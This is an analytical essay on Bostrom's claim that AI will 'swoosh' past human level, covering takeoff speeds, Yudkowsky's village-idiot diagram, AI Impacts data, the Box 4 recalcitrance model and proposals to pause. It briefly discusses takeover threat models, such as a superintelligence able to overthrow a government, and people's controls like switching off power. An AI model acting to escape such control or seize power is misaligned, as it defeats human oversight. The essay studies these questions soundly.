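# Bostrom's "Humanville Station": the claim that AI will not stop at human level

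## What the Humanville Station sentence claims

"Humanville Station" is a metaphor for the point at which machines match people in general intelligence, meaning common sense and the ability to learn, reason and plan across many kinds of problem. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) pictured AI progress as a train and human-level AI as a station on its line. He expected the train to go through without stopping. Whether he was right matters because a world with decades to adjust to human-level machines is in a very different position from one that gets far more capable machines the following month.

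### The passage and its purpose

The sentence comes on page 4, in a part of chapter 1 titled "Great expectations". Bostrom has just reviewed the poor record of AI forecasting. Since the 1940s, people have often predicted human-level machines in about twenty years, and the expected date has slipped by a year every year. He gives no date himself here. He writes that human-level machine intelligence "is not the final destination" and that the next stop is "just a short distance farther along the tracks". "The train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station", he continues, and he thinks it "likely to swoosh right by".

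The image leads into an older argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

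Good's argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone at everything, which puts it well past Humanville. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect AI to get from a typical person's level to that point quickly. It also leaves open how much each generation of machines improves on the last. If each one adds half as much ability as the one before, the improvements never end, but the total gain never reaches twice the first gain. Bostrom needs more than Good's argument to support his sentence, and he tries to supply it in chapter 4, where he considers how hard a human-level system would be to improve and how much effort would go into improving it.

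Bostrom also uses the image to criticize the founders of AI. They believed human-level machines were close, he writes, yet they "mostly did not contemplate" machines that go further, or the danger of such machines. Turing was an exception. Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing also imagined people turning off the power at strategic moments to keep the machines subservient.

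Bostrom told the story more firmly in a 2015 TED talk, and CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, published an excerpt. In the talk, AI reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more still. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the physicist he chose as his example of genius. He says the train "doesn't stop", where the book says it "might not pause", although he still calls the swoosh "likely". Vice printed another version, in which the step from human level to superintelligence "will be rapid". It seems fairest to judge his claim by the book, since he says in its preface that he placed each "might" and "probably" with care.

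### Human baseline, superintelligence, takeoff

The terms on page 4 are loose. "Superhuman-level machine intelligence" could mean a machine slightly better than a typical person or one that outthinks the whole species, and the second is further from human level. Bostrom is more precise on page 22, where he defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is clever only at chess.

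In chapter 4 he draws a graph of the ability of the most advanced AI system over time. One horizontal line is the human baseline: what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. He fixes it at 2014, so that it stays put even if people become more capable. A higher line marks the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, and vastly above that lies what he calls strong superintelligence. Takeoff is the passage from the human baseline to strong superintelligence. He sorts takeoffs by how long they last:

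- Fast: minutes, hours or days. People have almost no chance to deliberate, and the outcome depends on preparations they have already made.
- Moderate: months or years. Governments can use the institutions they have, but there is too little time to develop new ones.
- Slow: decades or centuries. People can negotiate treaties, train experts and try one approach after another.

Bostrom calls the slow case improbable and writes on page 65 that a takeoff "will likely be explosive". On page 77 he is milder, saying that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely but a slow one "cannot be excluded". A moderate takeoff can last for years, so "swoosh" does not commit Bostrom to a takeoff within hours.

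Many experts at the time expected a longer gap. On page 20 Bostrom reports a survey that asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Highly cited AI researchers gave a 5 percent chance that it would take two years or less and a 50 percent chance that it would take thirty or less. For all the groups surveyed, the combined figures were 10 and 75 percent. Bostrom thought a short gap was more likely than they did, though he also warned against reading much into small samples and subjective guesses.

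How long a takeoff lasts is separate from when it starts. Someone can expect human-level AI next year and superintelligence a century later, or human-level AI in a century and superintelligence within a week after that. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that differing views on takeoff length now explain much of the disagreement about AI risk. In her view, many people who worry little about that risk expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the real world.

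### Three claims in one image

Bostrom's few lines on page 4 contain three claims, which need separate evidence:

- No ceiling: machines will at some point surpass the ablest people.
- Short distance: ability far above the human lies only a little way beyond human level.
- No slowdown: progress is at least as fast around the human baseline as it was on the way there.

Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, suppose AI systems learn mainly by imitating what people have written and done. They quickly reach the level of their examples, but after that every gain has to come from slow experiments in the world. Two hundred years later they are far ahead of everyone. In this case human level was not a ceiling, but progress slowed there and AI still had a long way to go.

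Or suppose that one modest design change would turn a human-level system into a vastly better one, but nobody ever finds it. Every known training method levels off at the performance of a typical person, and funding runs out. AI then stays at human level, even though the distance to a much better system is short.

AI could improve at full speed past the level of a typical adult, then reach some limit at about the level of the best human experts. Because Bostrom's baseline is a typical adult, AI would have passed through Humanville without slowing down, even though it stopped near the top of the human range.

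A steady speed also does not guarantee a short trip. If AI takes eighty years to reach the human baseline, and strong superintelligence is the same distance beyond it, a train moving at constant speed needs another eighty years to get there. By Bostrom's definition, that is a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff requires either a short distance or a train that speeds up.

Even if AI has no ceiling at human level, its progress could still slow down there, though people commonly conclude otherwise. It is fairly easy to argue that there is no ceiling. A computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on as little energy as a brain does, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best human mind were also the best possible one. But these reasons don't show how fast AI will improve. Similarly, engineers could surely build a tower twice as tall as today's tallest, but nobody can work out from that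 how soon they will.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the extinction argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes close to this error. One section's heading denies only that there is a ceiling at human level, but the text below it describes human-level systems as "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence. It offers some evidence about speed from the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. That is good evidence of a short distance in Go. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. It takes a further argument to show that general ability behaves the same way.

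### Could people choose to stop?

Bostrom's sentence is a forecast, not a law of nature. On page 74 he expects the effort put into improving AI to grow during a takeoff, at least without "deliberate measures" to prevent it. Early in the takeoff, people cause this growth. As a system shows promise, researchers work harder, and projects hire more researchers and buy more computing power.

In a 2014 online discussion of the book, one reader asked why people could not make the train stop at Humanville. The reader proposed building the first human-level machines from chips with fixed circuits, giving them no radio or network connection, and making them depend on power cells that people replace periodically. Such a machine could understand its own design but not change it, much as a neuroscientist cannot upgrade her own brain by thinking about it. Others replied that whoever can build a human-level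 machine probably knows enough to build a better one, and that the machine could recreate itself as software on ordinary computers. They also argued that competition will lead someone to keep going, because stronger AI brings economic and military advantage. Competition looks like the hardest of these problems, since fixed circuits limit only the machines that contain them.

Legislation is one way to restrict other AI developers, at least within a country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to a *Reason* report that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

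Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has called for a narrower pause. Speaking as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants the AI companies to halt algorithmic progress until they can secure their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going badly wrong.

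If a ban or a pause held AI at human level, Bostrom's prediction would fail, but his account of what happens without deliberate measures might still be correct. It would be much stronger evidence against him if AI stalled at human level even though everyone was trying to advance it.

### What Bostrom has said since

Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* reported in September 2025 on Bostrom's interview with The London Standard. "It's all happening now," he said of AI progress, adding that he was "quite impressed by the speed of developments" in recent years. These remarks describe progress toward human-level AI and don't address what happens once AI reaches that level.

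Bostrom has since written at length about pausing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would give them about 1,400, then launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. Waiting is worthwhile only while safety research cuts that risk enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his basic formula gives a wait of about eight months for a starting risk of 20 percent, and a little over nine years for a starting risk of 50 percent.

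Bostrom's advice in the paper is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

The pause Bostrom recommends amounts to a planned stop at or near Humanville, which is hard to reconcile with a fast takeoff. A pause of several months is possible only if a system at about human level stays near that level until people decide to scale it up. In a takeoff of hours or days, nobody would have time to make that decision. Bostrom does not withdraw the 2014 forecast, and he declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely. He acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch, but "a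 more continuous and distributed process" of advances. A moderate takeoff, which the book always allowed for, would leave room for the pause.

Bostrom is wary of most ways of bringing about a pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to spend its lead on extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he estimates current leads at a few months. A government moratorium could last too long or push the work into the military. An international prohibition needs tight enforcement to prevent development from continuing in the least cooperative states, but such enforcement might make the ban permanent. A pause could even lead to faster progress in the end, because if hardware and algorithms keep improving while AI development stands still, developers could make an explosive jump once the pause is over.

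Bostrom adds that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. It also leaves out future generations. In a 2003 paper that did count them, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

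## How to measure the distance from village idiot to Einstein

The village idiot in Bostrom's TED talk comes from a diagram by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The diagram is the best-known argument that human-level AI is only a short way from AI far above human level. It has no units, though, so whether it is right depends on what distance along the line measures.

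### Yudkowsky's scale

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky draws two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot at the left end to Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky calls it parochial because people deal socially only with other people. On his own scale, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the scale extends far beyond them.

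Yudkowsky puts the two humans side by side because their brains are similar. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have minor genetic differences, or "engine tweaks", but Yudkowsky thinks these are nothing like the difference in design between a village idiot and a chimpanzee. He adds that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart.

The list of brain parts adds little to the argument, since a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The argument depends on human brains differing much less from one another than the brains of different species do.

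The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at the Singularity Summit in 2006 and told Yudkowsky, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, because he had read about planet-sized computers when he was twelve and already put them at the right end of the scale. He concedes that this is generalizing from fiction. His explanation also doesn't answer Hofstadter's objection, because the village idiot could be far below Einstein even if there is a great deal of room above Einstein.

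### The quotation and the caption

Bostrom introduces the scale on page 70, in a list of reasons why a system at human level might be easier to improve than people expect. He suggests that people underrate progress below human level, and quotes Yudkowsky on how this could happen. In Yudkowsky's scenario, anything less intelligent than the least intelligent person looks "dumb", so few people are impressed as AI passes the mouse and the chimp. Then AI crosses "the tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in "one month or some similarly short period".

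Yudkowsky says only that this "might" happen, and that the jump would be "apparently" sharp. His scenario doesn't require AI progress to speed up, but without a speedup the gap between the village idiot and Einstein must be extremely small. If AI takes seventy years to reach the village idiot and continues at the same speed, it can reach Einstein a month later only if the gap is 1/840 of the distance already covered.

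In the caption under his own version of the diagram, Bostrom writes that it will "almost certainly" be harder and take longer to build a machine as smart as a village idiot than to improve that machine until it is much smarter than any human. He sounds surer than Yudkowsky does in the quotation, but he claims far less. If the first step takes seventy years, the caption is correct as long as the second takes less than seventy, so it could be true even in a slow takeoff.

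The length of the human range depends a lot on who counts as the village idiot. Bostrom grants in his endnotes that human intelligence goes down to roughly zero, for example in patients in a permanent vegetative state. Measured from there, the range within our species might exceed the gap between any human and a superintelligence, so he limits the comparison to normally functioning adults. He also says that he drew intelligence as a single line to keep the picture simple, and that a profile of many abilities would serve as well.

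### Brain design, performance and development time

The diagram runs together at least three distances:

- Brain design: how much two brains differ as pieces of machinery.
- Performance: how much better one person does than another at tasks people care about.
- Development: how much work or time it takes to get a machine from one level to the other.

Yudkowsky's evidence is about brain design, and Hofstadter was probably thinking of performance. To forecast AI progress, we need to know how long it would take to develop AI from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, which doesn't follow from either.

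The small difference between human brains would help an AI developer whose system was built like a human brain with a few faults, but it wouldn't obviously help one whose system had reached the village idiot's level by some other route. A car with a flat tyre has almost exactly the same design as a working car, so it can be fixed within half an hour. No half-hour repair would make a horse-drawn cart as fast as a working car, even if the cart already went as fast as the car with the flat tyre.

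Katja Grace, who led the research project AI Impacts, wrote in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that it was "superficially plausible" to infer rapid AI progress from the similarity of human brains. Her project then looked for evidence on the other two distances.

### How widely people differ

Hofstadter seems to have been right about performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding by William Shockley that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Both examples compare only people who were good enough to be in the field at all. Similarly, the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, although their bodies have nearly the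 same design.

It is harder to say how much of this gap is due to intelligence. AI Impacts allows that practice and skills unrelated to thinking may account for some of it. In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to judging minds by their achievements. He argued that if two clones of Einstein had the same education, but one went to an asylum and the other was free to do physics, the second would look far more intelligent.

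Even if people differ widely in intelligence, that doesn't show that AI must take long to cross the range. AI Impacts argues this from genetics. Each generation adds harmful mutations to the human genome and natural selection removes them, so the number in circulation settles where the two balance. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people will always differ noticeably in intelligence because they carry different ones. How much they differ depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm an average mutation does, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain.

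Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. In AI Impacts' extreme example, a brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a living one, yet nobody would infer that an AI at the level of the dead could easily reach the level of the living. I think this is a good reply to the argument from similar brains. But by the same reasoning, Hofstadter's side can't infer a slow crossing from the wide range of human performance. Cases where AI has already crossed the human range are better evidence of how long the crossing takes.

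### How long AI took to cross the human range

In work done mostly in 2020, AI Impacts measured how long AI took to cross the range of human ability at a number of tasks. Its figures describe past systems, each built for one task.

Chess has the longest record. Elo points measure players' strength: a beginner has about 800, and the highest human rating ever is 2882. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program, in 1957, played at about beginner level, and a program first passed the highest human rating in 2006. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

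The other cases vary in how good the records are:

- Draughts: AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the first attempt in 1951, beginner level at about 1956 and superhuman play in 1994.
- Go: Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, starts with a program of 1968. Programs were better than beginners by 1987 and better than everyone in 2017.
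- Image recognition: AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test in which the player gets five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained volunteers had a median accuracy of 81 percent. AI passed that in 2012, and in 2015 it passed a trained annotator who made 5.1 percent errors.
- Eye disease: Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, found that the first automated system, in 1996, was already just below expert level at spotting diabetic damage to the eye. Google matched a group of eight ophthalmologists in late 2016.

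Bostrom's caption compares the time AI needs to reach the bottom of the human range with the time it needs to pass the top. The table makes the same comparison for each task.

| Task | Time to reach the human range | Time to cross it | Does the caption's comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years | No |
| English draughts | About 4 years | About 38 years | No |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years | No |
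| ImageNet | Over 14 years | 3 years | Yes |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Unknown; the first system was near expert level | About 10 years for the last stretch, by Johnson's figure; the dates given are 20 years apart | Unclear |

The comparison fails in all three board games. AI took over thirty years to cross the human range in Go, and the year of very fast progress that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites covers only the professional end of that range. Progress was also slow in StarCraft, a strategy video game, where AI Impacts puts the time from beginner to high professional level at about twenty years.

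But a chess beginner is a poor stand-in for a village idiot. Beginners play almost as badly as the rules allow, so a program that can play at all is already in the human range. The village idiot can recognize a face and follow a conversation, and AI took decades to learn such things. The comparison holds for image recognition, which is closer to what the caption describes. Still, the ImageNet result is weak evidence about idiots and geniuses, because it compares a few untrained volunteers with one trained person.

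Chess also shows that AI can take a long time to cross the human range without slowing down. From 1957 to 2006, the best program's rating rose by about 2,100 Elo points, or 43 a year. From 2006 to 2020, it rose by another 656, or 47 a year. The early ratings are rough, but on these figures chess programs took half a century to cross the human range and then kept improving at about the same rate.

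General AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, notes that doubling the hardware made a chess program only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger. She very roughly estimates, from the correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling brain size would make a person about 300 points stronger. At 60 points per doubling, crossing the human range in chess takes 35 doublings, or about 52 years if computing power doubles every eighteen months. At 300 points, it takes seven doublings, or ten and a half years. Crossing it in a month would be possible only if someone could get 128 times as much computing power at once and doubling hardware helped AI as much as Grace estimates doubling brain size helps people.

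### Why the range might look so wide

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing until he saw Grace's data. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tries to reconcile the two. He likes the argument from mutations but thinks it doesn't resolve the main puzzle, since the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

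People may do tasks like chess with mental hardware meant for something else. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds a terribly slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Most people may play chess in this roundabout way, while masters have found a way to use more of their brains' computing power. If so, AI should cross the human range quickly on tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander's counterexample is driving, which depends on seeing objects and coordinating movement. In 2017, it seemed to him that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

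Alexander also considers the possibility that AI is far above people in some parts of a task and far below them in others, so that its average falls within the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than human drivers but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. He accepts that this happens, but is surprised that the average falls within the human range so often.

The explanation he finds hardest to dismiss is that Hofstadter's picture is correct. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale of animal intelligence, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still much smarter than a chimp, but most of the scale lies within the human range. If AI takes five years to reach chimp level and continues at the same rate, it reaches the village idiot after twelve and a half years and Einstein after fifty. Bostrom's caption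 would then be wrong, since AI would take three times as long to cross the human range as it took to reach it.

This would still partly support Bostrom. Evolution got from apes to people in a short time, so if that step was so large, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He admits that AI had not been this easy to scale up so far, since better chess programs and better cars both took a lot of work.

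### Yudkowsky's concession in 2025

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the diagram had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism", but argued that the span was still less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

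Seven percent of 75 years is five and a quarter years, or 63 months, which refutes the forecast of "one month or some similarly short period". The forecast also fails if the period starts in 2024, because far more than a month had passed without an AI that Yudkowsky would call an Einstein. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had said that by a "fast" rise he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades.

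If AI needed about seventy years to reach the village idiot and got there around 2020, the comparison in Bostrom's caption is wrong only if AI is still not much smarter than every human in about 2090. Few people on either side of the argument expect it to take that long, so most of them can accept the caption.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had conceded too much. They said the diagram was about how much room there is above Einstein, and nothing AI had done since 2008 was evidence about that. This is a fair reading of the original essay, which gives no dates. But Yudkowsky replied that his mistake was about the time it takes to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. The passage Bostrom quotes is also about time.

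Others blamed the slow crossing from village idiot to Einstein on the way developers had built AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text that people have written. Far more of that text is ordinary than brilliant, so imitating it helps much less beyond ordinary ability. On this account, a system that learned in some other way might still cross the same distance in a month.

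That explanation may reconcile the diagram with the evidence, but it counts against the Humanville sentence, because it means that the most successful method of building AI does slow down near human level. Whether progress had slowed was also disputed. One critic of the explanation pointed out that the length of the tasks AI could complete had kept growing steadily, if anything slightly faster, after developers stopped relying so heavily on increasing amounts of human text.

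## How to calculate whether progress slows at human level

Chess and Go programs took decades to cross the human range, but none of them could do AI research. Bostrom's forecast concerns systems that do more and more of the work of improving AI. In chapter 4 he gives a formula for how fast such a system becomes more intelligent:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

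Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimization power doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast. Progress slows only when recalcitrance grows faster than optimization power.

Bostrom calls the formula "merely qualitative" until someone decides how to measure intelligence and effort. It is true by definition, because recalcitrance is effort divided by the improvement it produces. A record of AI progress therefore can't show on its own whether AI has become easier to improve. For example, the research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. But AI companies were also spending far more, so recalcitrance may have stayed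 the same or gone up.

### Why AI might become easier to improve

Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could fall when AI reaches human level, for several reasons:

- Late insight: programmers may lack one key idea when everything else is ready. Once they find it, AI could jump from below human level to far above it.
- Change of method: a system may have both narrow techniques and general reasoning, and use whichever works better. Improving the general reasoning makes no visible difference until it overtakes the narrow techniques. After that, the whole system improves as fast as the reasoning does.
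- Content overhang: a machine might read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at enormous speed. Within weeks it could master everything in the Library of Congress.
- Hardware overhang: if the first human-level program runs on a PC, a million dollars buys thousands of times as much computing power.
- Algorithm overhang: people may already have designed improvements that the system can adopt. Bostrom considers this less likely than the other overhangs.

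*Superintelligence 6* contains Katja Grace's notes on this chapter and the discussion that followed in the online reading group she ran on the book in 2014. She asked why a machine that reads at superhuman speed wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Cheap hardware raises the same problem, since developers would normally buy it as soon as it helped. She added that overhangs are one-off events. Another reader suggested that a system below human level might be unable to use these resources, but admitted that the sudden appearance of this ability would then need explaining.

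Grace has turned out to be right about content. Large language models train on internet text from the start, so they had learned from a great deal of it while they were still far below human level. Developers also train them on huge, expensive computer clusters, and Bostrom conceded on page 77 that nobody could cheaply scale up the first human-level system if it needed "pricey supercomputers". One kind of hardware overhang remains. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it can then run many copies.

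Grace also doubted the reasons about algorithms. A change of method and Yudkowsky's point that people underrate AI below human level both explain only how people could overlook progress that was already happening. A late insight could cause a real jump, but she thought this seldom happened on a large scale, and one could predict it for any technology.

### Crossover and the size of the effort

If developers have already used most of the overhangs, Bostrom's case depends on optimization power. He expects people to put in more effort once a system looks promising. Later the system itself supplies most of the effort, and he calls the point where this begins crossover. In symbols, crossover comes when

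O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

where O(project) is the effort of the team building the system and O(world) is the useful effort of everyone else. Beyond crossover, any gain in the system's ability brings a proportional gain in the effort going into its next improvement.

Grace accepted that effort would rise but objected that the chapter doesn't specify by how much, or where crossover lies. Effort rises on all sorts of projects that never outproduce the rest of the world. To show how far away crossover can be, she imagined Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's employees spend half a percent of their working time searching, this saves them 0.05 percent of it, which barely speeds up the next improvement. The rest of the world may also improve during a takeoff, partly by using AI, and this would move crossover further off.

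She also looked for evidence that extra money speeds up research. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but she found "surprisingly little relationship" between the funding and several measures of technical progress. This is only one field, and research can take years to produce results, but the finding is a reason not to assume that doubling the budget doubles the rate of improvement.

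### Bostrom's worked example

Box 4, on pages 75 and 76, puts numbers into the formula. People supply a constant effort, c, and the system's ability, I, doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds more ability than the one before for the same effort, so the effort needed per unit of ability must be falling. Recalcitrance is 1/I, and the formula becomes

dI/dt = c ÷ (1/I) = cI

Bostrom then assumes that the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself, so that its own effort equals I. At crossover I equals c, and the total effort is twice what people supply. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, growth from then on follows

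dI/dt = (c + I)I

To solve this, rewrite it as dt = dI ÷ [I(c + I)] and integrate from I = c. An 18-month doubling time means that c is ln 2 ÷ 18 per month. The time the system needs to become x times as capable as it was at crossover is then

18 × log₂[2x ÷ (x + 1)] months

A doubling (x = 2) takes about 7.5 months. A thousandfold gain takes 17.97 months, which Bostrom gives as 17.9. As x grows without limit, the fraction approaches 2 and the time approaches 18 months, where the equation has a singularity and I goes to infinity. Most of the growth comes at the very end, and going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold gain takes only about a week. Bostrom offers the model as an illustration and expects it to fail before the singularity, because of physical limits if nothing else.

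Box 4 measures time from crossover, which may come well after the system reaches human level. Suppose that when it reaches human level, people contribute N times as much effort as the system does. The same equation then puts the singularity 18 × log₂(N + 1) months after human level. If N is 10, that is about five years. If N is 1,000, it is about fifteen years, even though progress never slows and recalcitrance falls throughout.

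The surviving hardware overhang matters here because it affects how many copies of the system a developer can run. If a developer can run 1,000 copies that together contribute as much as all the people do, N is 1 and the 18 months apply from the start. The copies bring crossover closer even though no single copy becomes more intelligent.

Box 4 also assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that there can be no singularity if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), training a new leading model takes about three months. If the system in Box 4 improves in three-month steps, it is only about six times as capable after 18 months, and a thousandfold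 gain takes 30 months, which is still a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

### What if improvement gets harder?

Bostrom solves his equation for constant recalcitrance, which gives exponential growth, and for recalcitrance that falls as 1/I. He doesn't solve it for rising recalcitrance, but it is easy to extend the formula to that case. Suppose all the effort comes from the system, and recalcitrance changes as I to the power p. Then

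dI/dt = I ÷ I^p = I^(1−p)

If p is above 0, each unit of ability takes more effort than the last. The solution is I^p = I₀^p + pt, where I₀ is the starting ability, so in the long run I grows as t^(1/p). When p is ½, for example, I grows as the square of time. Progress speeds up even though the system gets harder to improve, because its effort grows faster than the difficulty. Progress is steady at p = 1, where the two grow equally fast, and slows when p is above 1.

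The claim that progress will not slow once the system does all the work therefore requires p to be at most 1. The table shows how much p matters. In every row, ability starts rising at a rate that would double it in one year if the rate stayed constant.

| p | What happens to progress | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (as in Box 4) | Speeds up to a singularity | 6 months | Just under 1 year |
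| 0 | Speeds up exponentially | 8 months | 7 years |
| ½ | Speeds up | 10 months | 61 years |
| 1 | Stays steady | 1 year | 999 years |
| 2 | Slows | 18 months | About 500,000 years |

In the row for ½, AI progress accelerates throughout, but a thousandfold gain still takes 61 years, which would be a slow takeoff.

The condition is stricter before crossover, while people still do most of the work. If their effort stays constant, progress slows whenever p is above 0. Whether AI progress slows at human level may therefore depend on how quickly companies increase their spending.

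Whether progress slows also depends on how one measures intelligence. The formula measures it by the design effort that the system can supply, and another scale could give a different answer. As Forethought points out, a chess program that gains Elo points at a steady rate is improving exponentially if one measures the odds that it beats a fixed opponent. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too.

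### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't make the remaining ideas any easier to find.

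Thorstad also finds a historical mistake in Box 4. Bostrom says that an 18-month doubling time, achieved with roughly constant effort, would be broadly in line with Moore's law and software advances. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that hardware became more recalcitrant, and AI even more so.

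He is right about the effort, but his conclusion about hardware doesn't follow. The effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-millionfold over those 43 years, so the effort needed to add one unit of capacity fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. Correcting Bostrom's mistake changes p from −1 to about −0.8, which still gives a singularity.

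Thorstad's case against Box 4 also depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteenfold.

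This is a serious objection to treating a computer with twice the power as twice as intelligent. It is a weaker objection to the feedback loop, which depends on research effort. Doubling the hardware may make an AI researcher only slightly cleverer, but it also allows twice as many to work. Twice as many researchers will usually make less than twice as much progress, since some duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. The value of p depends partly on how much less.

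Bottlenecks could also stop the acceleration. Thorstad gives the example of a process in which nine-tenths of the work can become faster and the rest can't. The whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. He also warns against projecting a curve too far. In 1960, a hyperbolic model that fitted past growth in the number of people predicted an infinite population by 2026.

### Automated AI research

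Recent versions of Bostrom's argument rely less on a machine that suddenly reads a library and more on copies of AI systems doing AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, opens *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), with "AI progress won't stop at human-level." He expects hundreds of millions of human-level systems to make a decade of algorithmic progress, at least a 100,000-fold gain, in a year or less.

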